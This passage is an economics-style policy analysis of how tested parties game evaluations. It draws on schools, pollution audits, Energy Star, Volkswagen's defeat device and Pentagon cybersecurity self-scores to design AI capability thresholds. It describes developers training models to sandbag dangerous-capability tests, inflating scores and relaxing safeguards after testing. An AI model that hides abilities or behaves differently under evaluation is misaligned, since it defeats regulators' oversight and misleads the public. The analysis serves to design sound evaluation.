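The scheme rewarded high scores but gave some schools a reason to sandbag. Campbell had also heard rumours of people giving a first test in a way that kept scores low, so that later gains would look larger. Whether an incentive pushes scores up or down therefore depends on how a score affects future targets as well as on the immediate reward.

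An AI programme could create the same problem if it paid Harrow for each year's improvement on the hacking test. Harrow could submit a weaker version this year and save some of its progress for the next. It would probably lose less by holding back than a school does, because students who get less teaching learn less, while Harrow could keep the stronger model and sell it to other customers.

### Bonuses that teachers had to give back

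The argument that only the direction matters depends on the assumption that people respond equally to a gain and a loss of the same size. Fryer, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2022) tested this assumption in an experiment with teachers in Chicago Heights, Illinois, reported in *Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Framing*.

Teachers could earn up to $8,000, depending on how much their students improved compared with similar students. Some received their bonus at the end of the year. Others got $4,000 at the start and had to return some or all of it if their students did worse than average. Teachers with the same results ended up with the same amount under either plan, so the main difference was whether they were earning money or trying to keep it.

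Over the two waves of the experiment, mathematics scores rose by 0.124 standard deviations when teachers could lose the money and by 0.051 when they could only gain it. The smaller increase was too little to rule out chance. These gains would move an average student to about the 55th and 52nd percentiles, respectively. The threat of loss had a large effect in the first year and none in the second.

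This is modest evidence that framing matters. An effect that disappears in the second year could be due to novelty or luck, and having cash early isn't quite the same as receiving a promise. The experiment measured students' scores, so it doesn't show whether fear of a loss makes people more willing to cheat.

Framing an incentive as a loss could in theory increase gaming, because a person who cares more about the outcome has more reason to pursue it by any method. Suppose that Harrow's managers treat a $50 million loss as seriously as a $75 million gain. If moving a score costs $5 million a point and the expected penalty is $20 million, they would be willing to move it by up to 11 points instead of 6. But a company with shareholders and a finance department may be less sensitive to framing than a teacher who has already spent the money.

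### Rewards that led to real learning

Rewards don't always corrupt the test. In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) randomly assigned 100 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, India, to bonuses based on each teacher's own students, 100 to bonuses based on the whole school, and 100 to no bonuses.

A teacher or school earned 500 rupees per teacher for each percentage point of average improvement beyond the first 5. The average bonus was about 3% of a year's pay. After two years, students in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than students in schools without bonuses.

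They also scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in science and 0.18 higher in social studies, subjects for which teachers earned no bonus. In the rewarded subjects, their scores rose both on questions like those in the textbooks and on unfamiliar questions that tested understanding. Teachers therefore probably did more than drill students for the test.

Several features of the programme may explain its success. Outsiders ran the tests, which made it harder to change answers. A student who missed the final test counted as having made no improvement, so teachers gained little by telling weak students to stay home. The bonus also rose gradually after the first 5 points, instead of jumping at a target as in many other schemes, so a teacher whose class was just short of some target had no special reason to cheat.

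Teachers in these schools also had plenty of room to improve, and were often absent. The bonuses didn't improve attendance, but teachers who were present reported giving more homework and holding extra classes. Teachers have less need to look for tricks if a little more ordinary teaching raises scores.

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) found a less encouraging result in Kenya, where prizes for teachers raised scores on the exams that counted towards the prizes but not on another test. Teachers mainly added exam preparation sessions. So the good result in India doesn't show that bonuses reliably improve learning, even in schools with a lot of room for improvement.

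### From schools to AI developers

Rates of cheating in schools are probably a poor guide to rates at AI companies. Individual teachers often had little at stake. Chicago didn't close or restaff any elementary school on probation during the period Jacob and Levitt studied, and the Indian bonuses were small. Harrow, with $50 million at stake, could employ a team solely to raise its score. But a company may need several employees to keep quiet about what they did, whereas a teacher can change answer sheets alone.

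Chicago had about 5,000 classrooms a year in the grades Jacob and Levitt studied, so they could identify unusual classrooms by comparing them with thousands of ordinary ones. The city retested only a little over 100 classrooms. A regulator with a dozen developers can't compare them this way, but it may be able to retest every advanced model.

School tests also change slowly. Texas kept the content of its test mostly the same from 1994 to 1999 and published the questions after each exam. Teachers had time to learn what earned points, and researchers had years of comparable scores. By contrast, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro more than tripled in eight months. Inflated scores could appear much faster in AI, and developers may move on to another benchmark before anyone measures the inflation.

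New York's experience with grading probably applies better to AI evaluations, because the score inflation there didn't depend on large bonuses or a particular kind of test. AI developers run many of their own evaluations, just as New York teachers graded their own schools' exams. Paying evaluation staff a fixed salary wouldn't necessarily make them neutral. The inflation in New York disappeared only after teachers from other schools took over the grading.

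Companies should also tend to choose the easiest way past a threshold, since this requires only that they prefer cheaper methods, but the easiest way will differ. A developer can train a model to hide a skill, whereas a school can't readily get a student to hide the algebra it has taught. A threshold that leads schools to teach more could therefore lead developers to hide their models' abilities if high scores triggered restrictions.

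That difference also affects which second test is useful. NAEP is a useful check on inflated scores because schools have little reason to inflate their NAEP results. To check for sandbagging, a regulator would learn more from work on which the developer wants its model to do well, such as finding security holes for paying customers.

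## What product certification and government purchasing show

Companies that need a certificate or a government contract resemble AI developers more than schools do. They know more about their products than the tester does, they can pay for help passing, and some of them need a low test result. The table sorts seven schemes by which result benefits the company.

| Scheme | What depends on the result | Result that suits the firm | Who tests |
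|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe privacy seal for websites | Customers' confidence | High, for trustworthiness | A private body that the website pays |
| Pollution audits in Gujarat | Fines, closure or loss of electricity | Low, for pollution | An auditor that the factory picks and pays |
| Energy Star label before 2011 | Sales, rebates and government orders | High, for efficiency | Mostly the manufacturer |
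| US limits on diesel emissions | Permission to sell | Low, for pollution | The manufacturer, with government checks |
| US fuel economy ratings | A tax and the figure on the label | High, for miles per gallon | Mostly the manufacturer, with government checks |
| Breakthrough designation for drugs | Faster development and review | High, for benefit in early trials | The drug company, with government review |
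| Pentagon cybersecurity certification | Eligibility for contracts | High, for security | Mostly the supplier |

Firms want a low reading in only two of these schemes, and both measure pollution, the closest match here to a dangerous capability. Pollution mainly harms people other than the customer, so customers have little reason to complain if the reading is false.

### Who applies for a voluntary certificate

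In the 2000s a website could pay TRUSTe, a private certification body, up to $7,999 a year for a seal meant to show visitors that it respected their privacy. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) examined whether sites with the seal deserved more trust, using SiteAdvisor's data on about half a million popular websites. SiteAdvisor's software automatically visited each site, gave it a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's programs on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware.

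| | Certified by TRUSTe | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy | 50 | 13,148 |

About 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. In this case, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site less after seeing the seal.

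Economists call this *adverse selection*. A dishonest site has a lot to gain from looking safe, so it will apply if the checks are easy to pass. TRUSTe relied largely on sites' own descriptions of their practices and had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a site to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman. If 12 of 100 applicants fail and 5.4% of the other 88 are untrustworthy, then almost five of the 100 were untrustworthy even if all 12 failures were good sites, which is still about twice the rate among uncertified sites.

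A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. A site could send people hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that visitors treated the seal as a general sign of good conduct. The comparison is therefore a fair test of the seal as visitors understood it, but a less fair test of whether TRUSTe enforced its own rules. The US Federal Trade Commission addressed enforcement directly in 2014, when it alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it advertised. The company paid $200,000 to settle.

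A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, did better. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the data were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the ordinary rate. A result that good would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so this is only weak evidence for stricter checks. Edelman writes that the advantage holds among complex sites, but the paper's estimate for those sites has the opposite sign. The journal version, *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011), reports that TRUSTe's disadvantage remains among complex commercial sites alone.

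BBBOnLine's checks were also slow. It had issued only 631 privacy seals when Edelman was writing, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

Adverse selection can occur without anyone falsifying a score. It could also affect the proposed state certificates for AI developers, because protection in lawsuits is worth most to the developer with the riskiest product.

### Who chooses and pays the tester

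Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times, samples the wastewater and smoke, and sends the results to the state regulator. The regulator can fine a factory, close it or cut off its electricity, so owners want low readings.

Each plant normally chooses its auditor and pays the bill. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples.

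Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. The other half, chosen at random, got a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
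- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the engineers also checked plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants over the legal limit for small particles in smoke, but the engineers found 59% over it. Auditors had also placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% in the engineers' measurements. So the bunching just under the limit came from the auditors' reports rather than the plants' emissions. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, perhaps because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

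Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more violations at plants that hadn't chosen or paid them. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and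 0.14 standard deviations.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change needs the others. An auditor could pocket a higher fee if nobody checked the work, and checks alone would leave plants free to hire the most lenient auditor. Some separate evidence supports paying auditors to be accurate, since the pollution they reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when those payments began.

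### Certification on paper

Energy Star is a US government label for products that use less energy. In 2010 the label could help a manufacturer sell to federal agencies, which generally had to buy efficient products, and the manufacturer's customers could often claim rebates or tax credits.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tried to get the Energy Star label for products that didn't exist. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators set up four fake manufacturers, using little more than websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and submitted 20 products. Energy Star certified 15, rejected 2 and hadn't responded about the other 3 by the end of the investigation.

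One of the certified products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. The application described it accurately, but an automated system accepted the efficiency figures as plausible, and officials thought probably nobody had read the description. A computer monitor got its label within 30 minutes. When an official questioned a dehumidifier's unusually high efficiency, the investigators confirmed the figure by email and the product passed.

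Only 4 of the 20 products needed any outside verification. Officials asked a trade body about a ventilating fan and rejected the fan after learning that the body had never tested it. They also rejected a light bulb because it lacked results from an accredited laboratory. An air cleaner, shown on its maker's website as a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it, passed because officials accepted an email in place of a safety file. They never ruled on the fourth product, a string of decorative lights.

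The threat of punishment wasn't very convincing either. Some forms warned that false statements were a crime but cited the wrong part of US law, and others had no warning.

GAO showed that the label was easy to fake, but not how many real manufacturers faked it. Its investigators had no business to lose if they were caught, and they didn't test the checks made after a product goes on sale. Some of those checks worked. After rivals complained about LG's refrigerators, the Department of Energy investigated how LG tested them and later ordered it to remove the label from some models.

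Since 2011, manufacturers have had to use recognised laboratories and get approval from an outside certification body. Certification bodies also arrange yearly tests of some products already on the market. The manufacturer still chooses and pays the certifier, so the reform kept the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed.

In both Gujarat and the Energy Star investigation, independent checks made a difference although the direction of the incentive stayed the same. Gujarat's plants wanted low readings under both systems, and false reports fell by about 80% when the plants no longer chose or paid their auditors. All of GAO's fake companies wanted high efficiency ratings, and officials rejected two of their products because they required outside evidence for those two. Together, the cases show that firms can get false results in either direction when nobody independent checks.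 They don't show that direction is unimportant, because neither case compares rewards for high and low scores under the same tester.

### A product that recognises the test

An independent tester can still get a misleading result if the product behaves differently during the test. Volkswagen could sell a diesel car in the United States only if it emitted nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, below a legal limit. From the 2009 model year, the company installed software that monitored steering, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In a laboratory test, a car runs on rollers at a known pattern of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel. When the software detected these conditions, it fully activated the pollution controls.

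On the road, the software made the controls less effective. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level. Volkswagen eventually admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they showed only that the car could run cleanly. The law was meant to limit what it emitted in ordinary use, so regulators had in effect measured the car's capability when they needed to know its tendency on the road.

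Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference by putting portable instruments in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that one model emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to adjust the software. California's regulator tested the adjusted cars and found that they still emitted too much. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted what it had done, after regulators made clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The company couldn't sell those cars without approval, so it lost sales each month it withheld the explanation.

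The Volkswagen case also shows what the Gujarat reforms would miss in an AI evaluation. A randomly assigned evaluator with a fixed fee would have no reason to lie about Harrow's score. But if Harrow had trained its model to fail the test, the evaluator would honestly report a false result. To catch this, the evaluator would need an equivalent of the drive on ordinary roads, such as an unannounced test that looks like a customer's normal work.

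### Notches in fuel economy rules

Sallee and Slemrod found that automakers made small design changes to get cars past the steps in the US Gas Guzzler Tax, and also fine-tuned ratings to improve the figure on the fuel economy label that new cars must carry. The label has no tax attached, so automakers apparently thought a slightly better number to show customers was worth some engineering work.

Other automakers have reported better fuel economy without improving their cars. Manufacturers do most fuel economy testing themselves, and the EPA repeats some of it. Its checks found lower figures than Hyundai and Kia had reported, and in 2014 the two companies agreed to pay a $100 million civil penalty in a case covering almost 1.2 million cars. According to the government, they had used favourable test results instead of the average of a larger number of tests, much as Harrow might run its hacking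 test three times and report the best score.

Hyundai and Kia wanted high readings and Volkswagen wanted low ones. In all three cases, outsiders exposed the problem by retesting the cars.

### Faster review for promising drugs

The US Congress created the breakthrough therapy designation in 2012. A drug company can request it if early evidence suggests that its drug for a serious condition may be substantially better than existing treatments. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants the request, it gives the company more advice, involves senior staff and can review parts of the application as they arrive. The company therefore wants its early trials to show a large benefit.

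Hwang, Franklin and colleagues (2018) compared 25 breakthrough cancer drugs with 33 others that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2017. Breakthrough drugs took a median of 5.2 years to reach approval, and the others took 7.1 years. Compared with the control treatment, breakthrough drugs delayed the worsening of patients' cancer by a median of 8.6 months and the others by 4.0 months, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. In solid tumours, 37% of patients responded to breakthrough drugs and 39% to the others. Rates of serious side effects were similar.

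So the designated drugs reached patients faster, but the study didn't establish that they were better. It was too small to rule out a real advantage, and it included only drugs that won approval, so any designated drugs that later failed were left out of the comparison.

Even if no company exaggerated its results, the designation would tend to favour lucky ones. Suppose a company has ten equally good drugs, each of which helps 40% of patients, and tries each one on 25 people. Chance typically moves a trial's response rate by about 10 points, so the best of the ten will show a rate of about 55% on average. If the company requests the designation for that drug, its later trials will probably look disappointing, because the drug still helps only 40% of patients.

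The consequences are limited because the drug still needs approval, and the FDA can withdraw the designation if later evidence is weaker. FedRAMP's priority route for AI services similarly gives suppliers a faster review, which they must still pass.

The name "breakthrough" may still influence people who don't know what it means. Kesselheim, Woloshin and colleagues (2016) found that most surveyed doctors would choose a drug with the designation over an otherwise identical one without it. A benefit that policymakers intended only to speed up review can therefore also help sell the product, which makes a favourable early result worth more.

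### The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification

Pentagon suppliers that handle sensitive but unclassified information have had to meet 110 security requirements since the end of 2017. At first, suppliers accepted the requirements by signing their contracts, and the Pentagon rarely checked whether they complied. In 2019 its inspector general found that suppliers weren't meeting them consistently.

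From late 2020, suppliers had to grade themselves and enter the result in a government database. A supplier starts with 110 points and subtracts 1, 3 or 5 for most unmet requirements, depending on their importance. The lowest possible score is −203.

The Pentagon had also begun work in 2019 on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which would eventually require outside assessments. The first phase started on 10 November 2025. In *Phased Implementation of CMMC Requirements Has Begun!* (2025), the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name) explains that this phase relies mainly on self-assessments, and reminds suppliers to submit formal affirmations with them. The second phase, a year later, would have made outside assessments compulsory for many suppliers.

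In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase. Officials feared it would push many companies out of defence work and cited compliance costs of more than $7 billion for small businesses, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). There were also too few assessors (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*). The security requirements and self-assessments remain in force, and the head of a technology company quoted in *CMMC* (Alspach, 2026) warned suppliers not to conclude that the programme is dead.

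The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses when it asked for comments. Over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That isn't surprising, since many respondents would have had to pay for the assessments. In *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*, Arrington (2026) argues against loosening the standard. Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, helped to create the programme and so also has an interest in its survival. In October the task force reviewing CMMC set out several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

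The suspension also qualifies Tillipman's argument that voluntary schemes can become conditions of doing business with the government. She had used CMMC as an example a month earlier. Officials can evidently suspend such a condition if it costs too much, at least when it affects thousands of small suppliers. A requirement for only a few large AI developers would probably meet less resistance over cost.

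Outside assessors also wouldn't have been fully independent, because suppliers would have chosen and paid them, as plants did in Gujarat. CMMC has accreditation and conflict-of-interest rules, but Gujarat also had rules against dishonest auditors, who could lose their certification. The shortage of assessors might have kept them honest for a while, because an assessor with a long waiting list has less need to please any one client.

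### False scores and the False Claims Act

The case of MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, shows how inaccurate a supplier's own score can be. In January 2021 it gave itself 104 out of 110. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it the correct score was −142. According to the US Department of Justice, the company didn't correct the government's database until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million to settle the case in 2025.

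Georgia Tech, a university that does defence research, paid $875,000 that year to settle allegations, including one that it had reported a false score of 98. The government alleged that the score described a "fictitious" computing environment instead of a system the university used for its defence work. This resembles a developer entering one version of a model in a test and selling another.

Whistleblowers exposed these cases, so the cases can't show how common false scores are. Broader evidence comes mainly from industry surveys. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two, by Kiteworks and CyberSheath. Both companies sell products or services that help suppliers comply, so they benefit if suppliers seem unprepared. A random sample of unannounced checks, like the one in Gujarat, would give a much better estimate.

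The government brought both cases under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth, so a supplier can't protect itself by refusing to look. A whistleblower can start a case and usually receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

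The Act increases both the penalty (*F*) and the chance of detection (*p*) in the earlier inequality. If Harrow used a false hacking score to win its $50 million contract, and a court decided that the government lost the full amount, Harrow would owe at least $150 million. A one-in-three chance of getting caught would then be enough to make the fraud unprofitable, even if changing the score cost nothing. An engineer who reported the fraud could receive more than $20 million. But the government may struggle to prove such a large loss, and most cases end in a settlement.

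The Act mainly protects the government's money, so it is much more useful against developers that exaggerate to win a contract than against those that sandbag to avoid a restriction. If Harrow instead hid its model's hacking ability to escape a three-month delay, it normally wouldn't have claimed any payment from the government. The government would need another law to punish the false score, and the engineer who knew about it couldn't collect a share of a recovery.

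## Designing thresholds so that an honest result pays

Most companies in the certification cases had a reason to push their results in only one direction. A developer whose model is good at hacking can have reasons to push both ways, because customers may pay for the same ability that a regulator restricts. Suppose a score of 60 triggers a delay that costs Harrow $50 million, but also gives it a reputation for building dangerously capable models that brings in $70 million of new business. If its honest score is 58, Harrow would gain $20 million by scoring two points higher. Inflating the score at $5 million a point would cost $10 million, leaving Harrow $10 million ahead. A regulator looking for hidden ability may not think to check for exaggeration.

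### Whether danger sold Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it wouldn't release the model to the public because of its hacking ability. No major developer had judged a model too dangerous for the public since OpenAI temporarily held back GPT-2 in 2019, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. About 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, got access through a programme called Project Glasswing to find and fix security holes in important software. Anthropic priced their access at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and set aside up to $100 million in credits.

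In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play" and said it worked. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports the same accusation from Altman, who runs the rival OpenAI. The AI critic Gary Marcus points out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the warning and that Mythos went on sale two months later. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that organisations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity".

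An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that executives' talk of danger also helps keep regulators away. If that was Anthropic's aim, it failed, because the government used export controls against the company's later models in June.

These arguments show that Anthropic had a motive to exaggerate, but not that it did. A company's valuation also tends to rise when it builds a better product. The test results are more useful, and they differ for the two skills Anthropic said had improved: finding flaws in software and turning known flaws into working attacks.

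The evidence on building attacks supports Anthropic. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2026) cites the company's report that Mythos Preview produced 181 usable attacks on the Firefox browser, compared with two for its previous flagship. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only 2 to 3 months ahead. Some of these scores came from the developers, and one of the tests behind Mythos Preview's lead was Anthropic's own.

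The AI Security Institute's tests, which Anthropic didn't run, support the same conclusion, though less clearly. GPT-5.5 finished the simulated attack on The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. That matched the first version of Mythos Preview the institute tested, but the newer version did twice as well. Epoch AI thinks some people saw no difference between the two companies' models because they were looking at the earlier version's results. Martin compared the first result to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper, because the network was so weakly defended.

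The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Project Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The security company AISLE says that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, which is heavily checked. Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* in June that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release details.

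The danger was probably good advertising, but much of it was also real. If Anthropic overclaimed, it was only about its model's ability to find flaws, which outsiders had no good way to test and for which the company held most of the evidence. It couldn't easily have exaggerated the model's ability to carry out attacks, because a model has to break into a network to pass AISI's test. Since developers have mixed incentives, the safest response is to have outsiders check high scores as well as low ones.

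### Paying developers to report a high score

A regulator can also create a mixed incentive on purpose, by rewarding developers that report a dangerous ability. Suppose the restriction costs a developer $50 million, concealment carries an expected penalty of $20 million, and the reward is *R* million dollars. A developer whose model is over the threshold ends up with *R* − 50 million dollars if it reports the true score and loses $20 million if it hides it. Reporting the true score is therefore at least as profitable as hiding it when the reward is $30 million or more.

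The reward also has to stay below 50. Above that, developers would profit from crossing the threshold, and one with a harmless model would have a reason to exaggerate its danger or to make it dangerous. If *K* is the cost of the restriction and *P* the expected penalty, the usable rewards are

*K* − *P* ≤ *R* < *K*

The width of this range is *P*, or 20 in the example. If the regulator never detects concealment, *P* is zero and the range vanishes, because the smallest reward that makes honesty worthwhile would already cancel the whole burden. A reward therefore can't replace detection, but it can make weak detection sufficient. Without a reward, the expected penalty would have to be 50.

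The calculation leaves out anything the developer loses by lowering the score to hide the ability. Any such loss adds to *P* and widens the range, as in the earlier inequality for when manipulation is worthwhile.

The range also differs between developers. If the restriction would cost a second developer 80, its reward has to be at least 60, which is more than the first developer's whole burden. A reward of 80% of each developer's cost would suit both, at 40 for the first and 64 for the second. But the regulator would have to know those costs, and developers would exaggerate them to get more money. If looking dangerous also brings the first developer 30 in new business, any official reward above 20 would make crossing the threshold profitable.

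A reward for reporting doesn't give a developer enough reason to look for abilities it hasn't found. In the earlier example, Harrow could spend 5 on a better scaffold that had an even chance of taking its model over the threshold. With a reward of 40, crossing the threshold would still leave Harrow 10 worse off, so building the scaffold would lose it 10 on average, including the scaffold's price. Harrow would need a reward of at least 60 to break even, which is outside the range. The regulator would do better to pay for thorough elicitation whatever the result, or to require it.

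The most serious worry is that such rewards would speed up dangerous development. Whether they would depends on what developers would have done without them. A developer that would have hidden its model's ability expected to lose 20, and with a reward of 30 it still loses 20, so crossing the threshold is no more attractive than before. A developer that would have been honest anyway used to lose 50 and now loses only 20. If most developers are honest, the reward mainly reduces what they lose by building dangerous models.

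The regulator can reduce this problem by choosing the smallest reward that works and giving it in a form that doesn't help the developer build its next model. Free computing power would be a poor choice. Paying for security or safeguard testing would be better, though it still frees up money that the developer can spend elsewhere.

### Protecting developers that disclose

Removing some of the disadvantages of honesty may be easier than rewarding it. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that a company that documents its system's weaknesses shows regulators, competitors and people suing it where those weaknesses are. A rival that says little avoids this, and a company can be harmed more by a risk it recorded but didn't fix than by one it never acknowledged.

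Suppose 15 of the 50 that Harrow loses by reporting honestly comes from lawsuits and from rivals using its report. If the regulator keeps the details confidential and courts can't use the report itself as evidence, Harrow loses only 35, and the smallest reward that makes honesty worthwhile falls from 30 to 15.

A developer could report a problem, do nothing about it and claim protection when someone gets hurt. To prevent this, the law would have to protect the act of reporting but leave the developer liable for failing to fix the problem. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a similar limit in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want safe harbours, which would protect good-faith safety research and auditing, to avoid creating a gap in liability and to apply only if auditors follow established good practice.

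Confidentiality also means that buyers learn less. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and giving the public a summary. A buyer would then have to trust that the summary was fair.

### Rewarding safeguards instead of capability

Developers have less reason to hide an ability if they can avoid the worst of the restriction by containing the danger. Suppose Harrow can avoid the delay, which would cost it 50, by building safeguards that cost 15 and proving that they work. Hiding the ability would then save it only 15 and carry an expected penalty of 20, so Harrow does better to report its true score even without a reward.

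Anthropic's releases in June followed a similar logic, although the company made the decisions itself. According to *Behold Mythos!*, it launched two almost identical models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and limited what the public could do with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how, a week earlier, the company had offered Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations that met its entry conditions. Marcus dismisses the safeguards as "tacked" on before Anthropic sold the model.

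If release depends on safeguards, developers will want their safeguards to look strong, and strong safeguards are easier to fake than hacking skill. A tester who gets past a safeguard has proved that it is weak, but one who fails may not have tried hard enough. A developer could hire cheap testers, plan only for unskilled attackers, or block only the tricks it expects the testers to use. It could also run strict filters during the test and relax them when customers complain, much as Volkswagen's cars met emissions limits only in laboratory tests.

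A regulator could pay outsiders for each way they find around a safeguard, so that they earn more by finding failures the developer would rather not see. Using several teams also helps. If ten independent teams each have a 20% chance of finding a particular hole, the chance that they all miss it is about 11%.

Safeguards on a public product also can't stop a thief from copying the model, or the developer from using it carelessly. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover the whole company, including its security and its internal use of AI. The regulator still needs some idea of what a model can do to judge how strong the safeguards have to be.

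### Presuming that a model is dangerous

A regulator that distrusts low scores could treat every advanced model as over the threshold until the developer shows otherwise. A low score on a hacking test wouldn't be enough. The developer might have to provide records showing that it tried thoroughly to elicit hacking ability, show that it had filtered the training data, and let outsiders try to bring the ability back through retraining.

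OpenAI did something close to this with GPT-6 Astra when it found the early results too strong to rule out its Critical level. Under the screening theorem of Bergemann and colleagues, testing reveals nothing useful when the most capable agents are also the most biased, which gives the idea some support.

On its own, a presumption makes a convincing low score more valuable and so encourages sandbagging. It works better if the developer can release the model with safeguards instead of proving it harmless. Suppose that safeguards cost 15 and that proving a harmless model harmless costs 10. The developer of a harmless model will pay for the proof. The developer of a dangerous one would have to fake the elicitation records and keep the ability hidden when someone tries to restore it. If that costs 20 and the expected penalty is another 20, the developer will choose safeguards. The two developers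 make different choices even if the regulator never learns either model's exact score. This stops working if faking the proof, including the expected penalty, costs less than 15.

Even so, every harmless model now costs its developer $10 million. Suppose, as before, that a dangerous model does $200 million of harm on average, and that the safeguards prevent all of it. Just over 5% of the models the rule covers would have to be dangerous for the benefits to exceed the costs. The share could be that high among the most advanced models, but very probably not among everything that companies sell as AI.

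### Tests that developers can't predict

Random private tests address the opposite problem, in which developers train for the test to win a privilege. In *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), Truong, Wang and colleagues study a game between a developer and an evaluator. The evaluator wants a model to be good at everything society needs but knows only some of the relevant tasks. The developer sees the rules and then trains its model to score as high as possible.

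They prove that an evaluator who publishes a fixed set of tasks can't guarantee the best result for society if the set leaves anything out, because the developer has no reason to train for the missing tasks. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a private list and scores the model on that, the developer has to prepare for everything it thinks might be on the list. If Harrow knows that attackers often break in through phones, it may train its model to find flaws in phones even though the evaluator has never thought of testing this.

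Let *μ* describe how much each kind of task matters to society, and *π* how likely the developer thinks each is to appear. The distance between them, *TV*(*μ*, *π*), is half the sum of the differences. If *B* is the largest possible gap between two models' scores on one task, society's loss from the developer's choice is at most

4 · *B* · *TV*(*μ*, *π*)

There is no loss if the developer's beliefs match society's needs. But the guarantee is loose, because the loss can never exceed *B* and so the formula is no longer useful once the distance reaches 0.25. The distance would be 0.25 if Harrow expected website attacks to make up 75% of the test when they deserved 50%, with reverse engineering making up the rest.

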